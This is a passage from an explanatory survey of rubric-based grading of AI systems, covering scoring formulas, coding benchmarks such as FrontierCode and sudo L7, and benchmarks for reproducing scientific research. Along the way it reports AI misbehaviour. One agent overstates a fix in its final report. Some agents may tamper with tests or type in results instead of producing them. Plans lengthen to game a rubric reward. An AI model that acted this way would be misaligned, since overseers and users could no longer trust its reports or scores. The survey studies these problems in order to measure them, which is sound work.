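Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss without rewording them, while new weights recovered none of it. In another version, which rewrote each group as a single description, partial credit for a group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit (36.3 against 36.8). Strictness within a group may therefore matter less than judging related criteria together. Every trained model in this comparison still scored well below the untrained one, so grouping reduced the trading but did not end it, and an output can still make up for failing one group by doing well on another.

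### Trees, thresholds and gates

A long rubric can arrange its criteria in a tree, as Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, do for replications of AI research. Each criterion scores 1 or 0, and each branch gets the weighted average of the items directly below it:

branch score = Σ (item's weight × item's score) ÷ Σ (items' weights).

The same calculation then combines the branch scores, level by level, into a score for the whole output. Suppose the two bakery groups become branches of equal weight. The memo scores 2/7 on the first branch and 5/5 on the second, for a total of (2/7 + 1) ÷ 2, or 64%. The value criterion now carries 36% of the total weight (half of 5/7) instead of 42%. If the branches had weights of 7 and 5, the total would be 7/12 again.

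Branch weights stop a topic from dominating the score just because it has many criteria. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, gives each category of criteria the same weight in every task, although the number of criteria that apply varies.

Some evidence suggests that such refinements make little difference. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of combining the same verdicts on the same criteria: a flat list and a tree, each with and without an extra weighting scheme. Across the four methods, the better of two answers got the higher score 72.2% to 73.2% of the time with one judge model and 71.3% to 73.3% with another. However, all four methods are forms of weighted averaging, so the result does not extend to rules that let one criterion cancel the points earned on others.

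A pass threshold turns a score into a yes or no:

result = pass if score ≥ threshold, otherwise fail.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for success at 7 points out of 10. Whether an output passes a given threshold can depend on the scoring formula. With a threshold of 60%, the bakery memo fails under the formula that gives it 7/12 (58%) but passes under the one that gives it 11/16 (69%).

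A threshold also makes heavily weighted criteria compulsory. If the pass mark is 70% of 12 points, an output can lose 3 points but not 4, so it can pass without the recalculation but not without the correct value. A threshold hides differences in quality too, because all passing memos get the same result, even if some barely pass and others are perfect, and so do all failing memos, from near misses to blank pages.

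With gating, the writer chooses the compulsory criteria directly, whatever their weights:

score = G × weighted share,

where G is 1 if the output meets every gating criterion and 0 otherwise. If the correct value is gating, the bakery memo scores 0, with or without a fabricated figure. An output can still trade the other criteria against each other, but only after it has met the gating ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a softer gate for tasks with images. It sets the reward to 0 if an output fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

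### When partial credit makes sense

Gating suits work in which one failure makes the rest worthless or harmful. In *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), AI agents carry out tasks at simulated banks, and an agent that breaks a mandatory requirement scores 0. One agent transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650, and points for a clear message to the customer would not make up for that.

Partial credit makes sense when an unfinished output is still useful. For example, a buyer could correct the denominator in the bakery memo and keep the analysis of the owner's departure. It also helps early in training, when few outputs are complete, because GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from if every output for a prompt scores 0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried merging each rubric into a single group, and about two-thirds of the sets of outputs had identical rewards.

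Partial credit can also change which model ranks higher. On the Bank-World tasks in which the user sends no further messages, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 against 0.438), but Opus earned full marks more often (42.0% of attempts against 38.5%). Gemini earned partial credit in 28 of its 200 attempts and Opus in 4. These 25 tasks are too few to say which model is better on either measure.

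Strict rules also magnify grading errors. If a judge wrongly fails the correct value in a perfect bakery memo, the weighted share of the positive criteria falls from 100% to 58%, but a gated score falls to 0. Requiring an output to pass every criterion is riskier still. If a judge model wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that an output meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect output has a 37% chance of passing every criterion in a rubric of 100.

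Poeltl and colleagues therefore require a spreadsheet's final calculations to be correct, which a program checks, but allow only a few violations of the other criteria at each level of importance. Gunjal and colleagues also tried replacing the formula with a single overall rating from the judge model, which was shown the rubric.

### Do the weights match what is essential?

All these rules except an unweighted count depend on someone choosing weights or gating criteria well. Aich and colleagues tested experts' weights in two ways, using simulated panels' votes on whether each criterion was essential.

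The first, ordering calibration, is the Spearman rank correlation between the sizes of the weights and the content validity ratios. It is 1 if the two rank the criteria in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Suppose the panel's "essential" votes on the bakery criteria are 5 for the value, 4 for the recalculation, 3 for showing the calculation, 2 for the owner's departure and 5 for the penalty. The sizes of their weights are 5, 3, 2, 2 and 4, so the correlation is about 0.95.

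Failure score retention measures how much of the score an output can keep after failing one core criterion and satisfying everything else. A criterion is core if most of the panel voted it essential. The formula takes the worst case:

failure score retention = the largest value of 1 − |wᵢ| ÷ Σ |wᵢ| among the core criteria.

If only the value criterion is core, the result for the bakery rubric is 1 − 5/16 = 11/16, or 69%. With the votes above, the criterion for showing the calculation is also core. Its weight is only 2, so the result rises to 1 − 2/16 = 14/16, or 88%.

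Retention can be high even when the weights are good. In a rubric with 20 core criteria, the lightest can have at most a twentieth of the weight, so retention is at least 95% however well the expert chose the weights. Retention averaged 95% over the 60 human-written rubrics.

Aich and colleagues could calculate ordering calibration for 48 of those rubrics. In the other 12, the panel gave every criterion the same ratio, so there was nothing to rank. The average correlation was 0.195, a weak tendency for heavier criteria to be more essential. The correlation was negative in the 10 rubrics whose weights favored less essential criteria.

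Chance could account for much of that. The rubrics had about 15 criteria on average, and a rank correlation over so few items typically varies by about 0.27 by chance. Even if the true correlation were 0.195 in every rubric, about 11 of 48 would come out negative on average. By this rough estimate, a negative correlation for one rubric is weak evidence that its writer got the priorities backwards.

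Aich and colleagues also moved weight from core criteria to others in 35 rubrics. At the mildest of three levels, the average correlation fell from 0.19 to −0.52, and at the most severe level retention rose from 95.6% to 99.6%. Of the 17 signals they had used to detect other faults, 16 did not react, so the two new measures help detect a fault that those signals miss. But the panel's votes determined both which criteria lost weight and how the measures scored the result, so the experiment shows only that the measures detect departures from the panel's view, not that the view is right.

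The panel may have had less information than a rubric's author, because the simulated experts could not know what a particular client cared about. The check with other models covered three faults in the wording of criteria but did not cover the weights.

The panel's judgments also measure something different from a weight. A memo must be readable to be useful, but an expert may give readability only one point because nearly every output is readable. The measures also don't account for gating. If the correct bakery value is a gating criterion, an output that fails it scores 0, but the retention formula still gives it at least 69%.

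The 10 negative results are therefore a reason to review those rubrics, but they don't show that the experts were wrong. A fairer test would give practitioners two outputs for the same task without showing them the rubric. One output would fail only a heavily weighted criterion that the panel called inessential, and the other would fail only a lighter criterion that the panel called essential. If practitioners consistently preferred the output with the lower rubric score, that would be good evidence against the experts' weights.

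## What do rubrics for code check that tests miss?

A program can be checked by running it, so most benchmarks for coding agents (models that read and edit files and run commands) grade with tests. A test suite runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.

The best-known benchmark that grades code with tests is SWE-bench, from 2023. Each task gives an agent a problem reported in an open-source project and the project's code from just before the fix. The agent writes a patch, a set of changes to the files, without seeing the tests. The patch passes if certain tests that used to fail now succeed and the other tests still succeed. A wrong patch can pass, which Lu and colleagues call a false positive, and a correct patch can fail, which is a false negative.

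### How often tests misjudge a patch

In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described an audit of 138 of those tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). These were unusually hard tasks, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty tasks are still 16% of the 500.

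Most of the faults produce false negatives. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a specific implementation detail. One task asks for a diagram tool to show type information, but its tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests cover features missing from the description. For example, the original fix to a function called `nthroot_mod` dealt with three separate problems, and the tests check all three even though the task describes only one.

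Unfair tests also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description does not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. For about 69 tasks (9.4%), engineers most often chose weak test coverage, which lets an incomplete fix pass, as the main fault.

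METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides more direct evidence on false positives. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That estimate allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The researchers measured this inconsistency by slipping human-written patches known to be good into the review, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*.

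Many of the rejected patches did not fix the underlying problem, as The Decoder notes, so better tests could have caught some of them. Tests would have been less help with other faults METR has found. Its *Research Update* (2025) judged patches for missing documentation, inadequate tests and poor code quality, as well as whether they worked.

The 50% figure comes from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems with quality and project standards.

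### FrontierCode: six kinds of check on a patch

FrontierCode turns the maintainer's decision into a rubric. Its criteria cover six axes, and most of them do not need a judge model:

| Axis | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| Behavioral correctness | Runs hidden tests, which a model may first adapt to the patch |
| Regression safety (nothing else breaks) | Runs a command that must finish without an error |
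| Mechanical cleanliness (build and formatting) | Runs a command that must finish without an error |
| Test correctness | Runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Checks which files changed and by how much, sometimes with a judge model |
| Code quality | Has a judge model read the patch against a written criterion |

The adapted tests address cases like `get_annotation`. If a patch gives a function a different name, a language model edits the tests, or sometimes the application code, so that the names match. The verdict still comes from running the code against the tests. But the model's edits could also let a patch with a real fault pass.

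The check on the agent's own tests is clever but weak. A test that passes on the broken code doesn't capture the problem, but a test that merely calls a newly added function will fail on the old code just because the function doesn't exist there.

Lu and colleagues illustrate the judge model's purpose with a C++ program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The task is to route all of them through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the prefix "warning:" and writes to standard error, the stream programs use for error messages. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through `LOG_WARNING()` and wrote the rest directly to standard error.

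The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's current output could tell the two versions apart. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer made proper use of the function a gating criterion, which FrontierCode calls a blocker, so the patch scores 0.

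Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) draws its tasks from 55% more code repositories than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files on average, and its tasks have 43% more gating criteria. It also puts a new emphasis on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer from the code. For instance, if the prompt reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the agent should fix both.

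| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from about 11 points to 28. Every score fell, partly because each additional gating criterion is another way to get 0 and because the tasks are larger. The table alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

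Cognition trained its own model, SWE-2, from Kimi K3 (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). SWE-2 lost more than half its score on the new version, so there is no sign that the new criteria favor it. Outsiders cannot easily check the criteria, though, because Cognition keeps the original tasks private to prevent models from training on them.

The company's main accuracy claim is also unclear. Lu and colleagues write in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it produces 81% fewer false positives and false negatives than "other leading benchmarks". Either would be a real improvement, but both figures are relative to benchmarks with serious faults.

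### sudo L7: grading the whole attempt

FrontierCode grades only the patch, while *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) grades everything the agent did, from the commands it ran to its final report to the user. The benchmark, from the data company Surge AI, is named after the job grade of a staff engineer, who often has to work out what a vague request requires.

Engineers at that level or above wrote its 60 tasks, 38 of them in private code from three companies. A typical request is "Make this faster" or "Can we safely cache this?", and sometimes the right output includes no code. Every task starts from a point where a leading model had failed, so the pass rates are weak evidence of how well agents do on ordinary work.

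The rubrics contain 1,287 criteria, with a median of 22 per task. The authors assign one of four severities to each, apart from 90 criteria for extra credit:

| Severity | Meaning | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Crux | The point of the task | 69 |
| Critical | A miss sinks the work | 305 |
| Major | A miss may sink the work | 632 |
| Minor | Worth getting right, but rarely decisive | 191 |

The grader is a model, GPT-6 Sol, that works as an agent. It reads the record of the attempt, inspects and runs the code, and in some tasks opens the application in a browser. In 44 tasks, a program first runs automatic checks, usually the project's own tests. The grader must weigh the results with the other evidence, so passing the tests does not by itself determine the grade on any criterion. Cheating is also harder because the grader can see whether the agent has tampered with the tests.

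The grader gives each criterion a verdict of pass, partial or fail, with reasons, without seeing the severities. A program then applies the severities, and an attempt passes only if every crux and critical criterion gets a full pass. There are 374 of these gating criteria, about six per task.

Of the 374 criteria, 203 (54%) have no tag for functional correctness. Most of these 203 concern conduct, such as whether the agent checked its work, questioned a mistaken assumption or reported truthfully. Criteria of that kind appear in 55 of the 60 tasks, so in nearly all of them an attempt can fail even if its code works. These counts don't show how often that happens, because an attempt that reports badly may also contain broken code.

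In one case, the agent's own tests did not reveal a failure. A user of a charitable-giving app asked for a way to split donations across several organizations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure for this, and 267 tests plus four browser tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and Opus had come across the relevant code while exploring. The project now had two mechanisms for the same job, and its programmers would have to maintain both. The rubric rewards an agent for pointing out the existing feature and asking what the user needs. Nobody answers questions during an attempt, so the agent has to ask in its final report.

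Other tasks reward the agent for warning the user about a risk. In one, the user asks the agent to fix a typo in a configuration file for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and networks. The fix is trivial, but deploying it could replace the load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The agent has to say so before anything is deployed. Heiner and colleagues mix the two kinds of task because a benchmark containing only tasks with hidden dangers would reward an agent that is suspicious of everything.

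The strict rule also penalizes overstatement. In a task about unreliable fraud labels in a dataset, Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it failed because its report began with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed and what it could not fix without the actual data. Some users would prefer the larger repair, even with a careless report. The authors gave priority to an accurate report, reasoning that one false claim makes a reviewer doubt the rest.

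On the leaderboard of November 13, 2026, 19 models had attempted each task three times. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 52.2%, followed by Sonnet 5.5 with 50.6% and Opus 5.5 with 46.1%. The older Claude Fable 5.1 and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed between 31% and 34% of their attempts, and no other model passed more than 18.9%. With 60 tasks, the margin of error for a model near 50% is 7 to 13 points, depending on how similar its three attempts at a task tend to be. The order of the top three is therefore unsettled, but the 20-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 is too large to be noise.

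### Rubrics that a model writes after reading the code

Hand-written rubrics like these are too expensive to produce for every code change. A model can write one from the task description in seconds, but the rubric tends to be vague if the model hasn't seen the code. For one task, a rubric written this way required a change to "the kbd role implementation file that contains HTML generation logic". After the model explored the repository, its rubric named the exact class and file.

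*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this difference between rubrics and tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searches the repository and writes around 20 criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. The criteria cover which files change, whether the patch meets the request, whether it cheats (by weakening tests, for example) and how the code should behave when it runs. GPT-5 then reads the patch and marks each criterion as met or not, without running any code. The score is the weighted share of criteria met.

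To test the method, two Qwen models each wrote 16 patches for every task in SWE-bench Verified. Each method of selection then chose one patch per task, and the hidden tests decided whether the choice was correct:

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By tests that a model wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By similarity to a model's own solution | 35.0% | 49.6% |
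| By a judge model with no rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By the rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By the hidden tests themselves | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics closed more than half of the gap between random and perfect selection. When Sonnet wrote them without access to the repository, results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. For Qwen3-32B, that drop erased the rubrics' lead over a judge model with no rubric.

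The comparison treats the hidden tests as the truth, so a rubric is marked down whenever it correctly rejects a bad patch that passes them. For example, in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, saving a chart with a smaller chart set inside it caused a crash. A patch stopped the crash by reporting the inner chart's size as zero, and the tests passed, but the layout of the saved image no longer accounted for the inner chart. The rubric exposed this fault because it required the inner chart to keep its position and size. However, it also required the fix to set a particular variable in a particular method, which would penalize a sound repair made elsewhere.

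Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, in a sample of 100 tasks. In 54% of cases, the failed criterion pointed to something worthwhile, such as a root cause that the patch had missed. In the other 46%, it was redundant, overly specific or otherwise of little value. GPT-5 made these classifications, so the percentages are a rough guide until engineers repeat the work.

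In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to compare agents on a company's own code, where tests may not exist. They told the rubric-writing model to include only criteria that any correct solution could satisfy. They also hid the criteria's weights from the judge model to keep them from influencing its verdicts. A typical rubric cost about 25 cents to generate, and grading each patch cost about half a cent.

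In a comparison of rubric scores with test results for 7,291 patches from 15 systems, a patch that passed scored higher than one that failed on the same task 82.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking the systems by the average score of their failing patches gave almost the same order as ranking them by pass rate (a rank correlation of 0.968). The rubric distinguishes near misses from hopeless attempts, which tests count alike as failures.

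Their case studies show errors by the tests, the rubric and the judge model:

| Task | Rubric score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| django-16667 | 1.0 for nine patches that failed the tests | The tests require the text "0-0-0", which the task never mentions |
| django-14122 | 0.083 for a patch that passed the tests | The patch breaks a related feature that the tests do not cover, but some criteria also demand the reference solution's method |
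| astropy-8707 | 0.943 | A malformed line stops the code from loading, and the score barely reflects it |
| django-10914 | 0.76 for three patches, 0.24 for another | The judge model gave different verdicts on the same effective change |

A simple syntax check would have found the Astropy error, and running one before applying the rubric would take almost no time.

A larger problem is that scores depend on which rubric the model writes. When Gerek and colleagues generated new rubrics for the same tasks, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as they did when grading was repeated with the same rubric. The projects' own fixes averaged only 0.814, and 47 of the 500 scored below 0.5. A low score for one of these fixes can mean that a criterion is too narrow, the judge model made a mistake or the fix itself was imperfect.

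The rubrics also favor patches that resemble the project's own fix, despite the instruction to accept any correct solution. Passing patches that resembled the fix outscored failing patches 87% of the time, compared with 76% for passing patches written differently. The model that wrote the rubrics was not given the fix during the study, but its training data may have included it.

### One maintainer's taste

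One objection to rubrics for code quality is that they only record what one person likes. Another maintainer might have accepted Opus's version of the warnings, since the task says that warnings always go to standard error. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) argues that having more maintainers and researchers review a subjective judgement makes it more consistent and easier to trace, but not objective. Lu and colleagues themselves call rubric design "inherently subjective".

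One reply is that contributors have to satisfy the maintainer's preferences, whatever their source. A project's conventions help determine whether it would accept a patch, and FrontierCode gives the agent written guidelines on style and testing. The LOG_WARNING task also calls for the new function to "encapsulate all warning logs", which supports the strict reading. But METR had to correct for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions, so even maintainers do not apply a fixed standard.

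Tests contain arbitrary preferences too. Somebody chose the name `get_annotation` and the text "0-0-0", and patches failed for not matching them. Reviewers can at least read a plain-language criterion and dispute what it requires. The apparent neutrality of tests is therefore a weak reason to prefer them, though any particular criterion may still be wrong.

Rubric writers can reduce the influence of taste by describing results and leaving the method open. FrontierCode tries to do this by testing each rubric with a valid alternative solution. Heiner and colleagues give a sample criterion for a system that receives automatic messages from business partners. The user wants the system to confirm failed messages as received so that the partners stop resending them. The criterion accepts any design that keeps a failed message from being lost, or a warning to the user that it could be, and includes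 the instruction "Judge the outcome, not the route". This approach works well for lost data but less well for readability, where the grader is reviewing how the code is written.

A team that disagrees with the priorities in sudo L7 could also change them without regrading anything, because the benchmark stores each verdict separately from its severity. For example, it could stop treating an overstated report as a reason to fail.

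*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) draws on more people from the start. The team analyzed people's reasons for preferring one coding result over another, and experts turned these into 11 dimensions of quality. Accuracy carries 50% of the weight, code quality 35% and user experience 15%. Two people score each result independently, a third settles the final score, and the team refines the scoring descriptions until people largely agree. No single maintainer's habits can dominate such a rubric. But the same 11 dimensions apply to all 129 tasks, so the rubric can't include a criterion as specific as the one about `LOG_WARNING()`, which only someone who knew that project would have thought to write.

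## How is open-ended scientific work graded?

A maintainer can run a patch to see what it does, but a scientific conclusion is harder to check. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure, and two AI agents study whether it does. One agent compares people who chose to take the drug with people who did not, and reports that the drug works. This answer is right, but the evidence does not support it, because the people who chose the drug may also have eaten better. The other agent correctly analyzes a small randomized trial and reports that the data cannot settle the question. Checking only the final answer would pass the first agent and fail the second, even though the second did better research.

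A rubric can give credit for the steps that lead to a conclusion. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide which steps good research needs, and often takes them from one published study.

### Repeating a published experiment

Scientific work is simplest to grade when the study's method and result are already known. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues gave agents 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. The agents had to write all the code needed to reproduce each paper's results, without using the original authors' code.

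One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the authors clarified vague passages, but it never sees the rubric. The team kept splitting each requirement until an expert could check it in less than 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, or about 416 per paper.

When the agent finishes, the evaluators copy its code to a fresh machine and run it there. This separate run helps them tell real results from numbers that the agent simply typed into a file. A judge model then grades three kinds of criteria:

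| Kind | What the output must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code appears to implement a requirement correctly | Code exists to generate and grade a model's predictions |
| Execution | The fresh run carried out a step | The evaluation ran on every dataset and recorded the scores |
| Result match | The fresh run produced evidence of the paper's finding | Removing one part of the method lowers the average score in every setup |

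The first two kinds give credit to an agent that builds the experiment properly but does not get the expected result. Writing the code is easier than reproducing the results. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a version of the benchmark that grades only the code, and 24.4% on the full version.

To check the judge model, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand. The judge they chose, o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of true passes it finds. Its accuracy was also 0.83, so it disagreed with the human graders on about one criterion in six. Random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of criteria, but consistent leniency would not. Grading one submission with o3-mini cost about $66, whereas a human expert would have needed tens of hours.

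When PaperBench launched in April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score in the main test, at 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning researchers who had or were pursuing a PhD scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. The o1 model scored 26.6% on the same papers. These models are several generations old, so their scores don't indicate how well current models would do.

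*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that covers other disciplines, with 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, optics, chemistry, biology and robotics. These tasks require specialist simulators, whereas machine-learning experiments mostly use similar software. A simulation can run without errors and still represent the wrong physical object.

For each task, an expert first reproduces the result privately to confirm that it can be done. The expert also lists valid alternative methods and the evidence the claim needs. After an agent submits its work, the evaluators delete its output files and run its code again offline. Only files from this second run count as evidence. For example, a claim that a simulation settled on a stable answer needs a record from the second run to prove it.

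GPT-6 Astra, the best of the ten models tested in October 2026, earned 59.1% of the points on average. But it fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 studies, meaning it scored above 90% on them. For 71 of the studies, no model achieved a full reproduction.

The models did better at building and running experiments than at confirming the claim. Their average scores were 62.7% for modeling, 61.8% for execution and 42.9% for validation. On a task about a device that couples light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for execution but only 41.9% for validation, because its simulated device coupled in too little light of one polarization.

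PaperBench and PaperBenchX use different papers and rubrics, so the rise from 21% on the first to 59% on the second does not measure progress. Even within PaperBenchX, average scores ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

### Points for intermediate steps

*FrontierScience* tests AI on scientific questions for which there is no paper to follow. Wang and colleagues had 45 scientists write the questions from their own specialties. Each question was meant to take a researcher at least three to five hours, and its ten-point rubric covers the intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer.

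One question asks how replacing certain nitrogen atoms changes the properties of phthalocyanines, a family of ring-shaped molecules. An answer earns a full point for explaining that the traditional method forms all the nitrogen bridges at once, so chemists have little control over those positions. It earns half a point for mentioning the method's limits without this detail. An answer that gave only a correct conclusion would miss such points.

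GPT-5 grades the answers, and an answer needs at least seven points to pass. In the scores published in January 2026, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied for first place, each passing on 25% of the research questions. Newer models may do much better. The writers had discarded or changed questions on which OpenAI's own models scored highly, so the set was probably harder for those models than for their competitors.

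Giving credit for intermediate steps reduces the reward for a lucky answer, but an answer can still pass if it leaves out the argument its conclusion depends on.

### A high score on an unanswered question

Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*, address this problem by giving each output two separate grades. Their October 2026 benchmark, PhysClosureBench, has 50 physics tasks based on published studies. The researchers reproduced every source result before including it. Each task specifies a question and its physical setting but lets the agent choose the method.

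The first grade is a points total, with 20 criteria worth half a point each. The second is the level of research closure, which measures how fully the investigation resolves its question:

| Level | State of the investigation |
|---|---|
| RC4 | All the essential evidence is there, and the limits of the conclusion are justified |
| RC3 | The evidence supports the main conclusion, but a check or limit is missing |
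| RC2 | The core evidence exists, but a key requirement, such as the explanation, is unresolved |
| RC1 | An essential result is missing |
| RC0 | The central result is invalid or absent |

No points total guarantees a particular level. For example, an agent asked why a signal changes could set up the calculation correctly, produce every curve and check the numerical accuracy, but miss all four criteria about the cause. It could still score 8 out of 10 without answering the question.

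Of the 229 attempts that scored at least 8, 83 (36%) fell short of RC4, and 55 of those reached only RC2. In one high-scoring attempt, the agent completed most of the numerical work, producing the requested spectra and separating the contributions to the signal, but it never explained the results by connecting them to a physical mechanism.

A smaller gap can also matter, as in a task about the attoclock, an experiment in which a rotating laser field pulls an electron out of an atom. The electron leaves at a slightly different angle from the one the laser alone would produce. Physicists often discuss this offset as a measure of time, but the atom's pull also bends the electron's path. The agent must determine whether this bending explains how the offset changes with the laser's intensity, and whether the explanation still holds when the atom's pull fades more quickly with distance.

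GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the offsets, identified the trends and explained them, and scored 9.5. The simplified model assumes that the electron has to tunnel out of the atom, but the agent's own check had shown that, in the reference case, the field at the highest laser intensity was strong enough that the electron might not have to. The report nevertheless described this intensity range as more favorable for the simplified model. The attempt reached only RC3 because the report supported its explanation but did not identify where that explanation stopped applying.

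Kimi K3 reached RC4 on the same task, partly because it limited its conclusion to the conditions under which the model was valid. A careful investigation can therefore earn the top level with a modest conclusion, though it might not if graders checked for one expected answer instead.

The grading rules also separate the agent's reasoning from the judge model's. The judge may graph the agent's data to check a result, but the agent gets no credit for a pattern in that graph that it didn't identify itself. Without this rule, a capable judge could complete an unfinished argument and then give the agent credit for it.

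Both grades depend on the judge's accuracy. Five physicists reviewed a selection of its verdicts on individual criteria and agreed with 81.8% of them. Agreement fell to 75.9% for criteria linked to closure, and the physicists did not grade the closure levels. One mistake about an essential requirement can change the closure level, so the 36% figure is approximate, but the examples show that the problem is real.

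Results also varied between attempts. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the seven models, reached RC4 in at least one of three attempts on 50% of the tasks, but in all three on only 18%.

### Training a model to plan research

Researchers can also use rubrics before running any experiment. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that other models drew from published papers.

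For each paper, Llama 4 Maverick picked out up to three new ideas. It described the problem each idea solved, without giving away the solution, and wrote 15 criteria for a good plan. Its instructions were to include only essential features and to leave out specific results that nobody could have predicted. It also summarized the paper's approach as a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 reduced each list to ten criteria and chose the best problem from each paper. For machine learning, this produced 6,872 training problems.

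The model being trained was Qwen3-30B, which is fairly small. It wrote eight plans for each problem, and a frozen copy of the original model graded them. A copy can be a useful grader because checking a plan against a rubric and a reference solution is easier than writing a plan.

The grader also applied seven general guidelines to the part of the plan relevant to each criterion. For instance, that part had to be specific, well justified and no more expensive than necessary. A criterion counted as satisfied only if the grader found no violation. The reward was

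reward = (criteria satisfied ÷ 10) − (1 if the plan was too long or in the wrong format, otherwise 0).

Plans could be at most 750 words. In early experiments without a limit, they grew much longer, because a longer plan has more chances to address each criterion. Training used GRPO to compare the eight plans for each problem.

In a separate test, a smaller model trained with both rubrics and guidelines satisfied 29.7% of criteria, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 20.9% with the guidelines alone and 19.8% with the rubrics alone. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions lowered its score from 12.0% to 3.4%. It copied their style but began to miss explicit requirements.

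Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained versions of Qwen3-30B. Three experts judged each of 100 problems, with 45 minutes for each comparison:

| Question | Experts who preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
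| Which is more thorough and sound? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The experts made these choices before they saw the rubrics, so the criteria could not have influenced them. This is good evidence that the training improved something experts value, though average ratings rose only modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were predicting which ones would give "better results".

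With training, the plans also became more complicated. Each criterion in these rubrics rewards a plan for including something, and only the guideline on cost discourages unnecessary steps. The grader applied that guideline badly. During training it rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less and less efficient. Goel and colleagues suggest that human researchers could remove the extra steps, but that would take some of the time the plan was supposed to save.

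### Does a rubric from one paper punish other methods?

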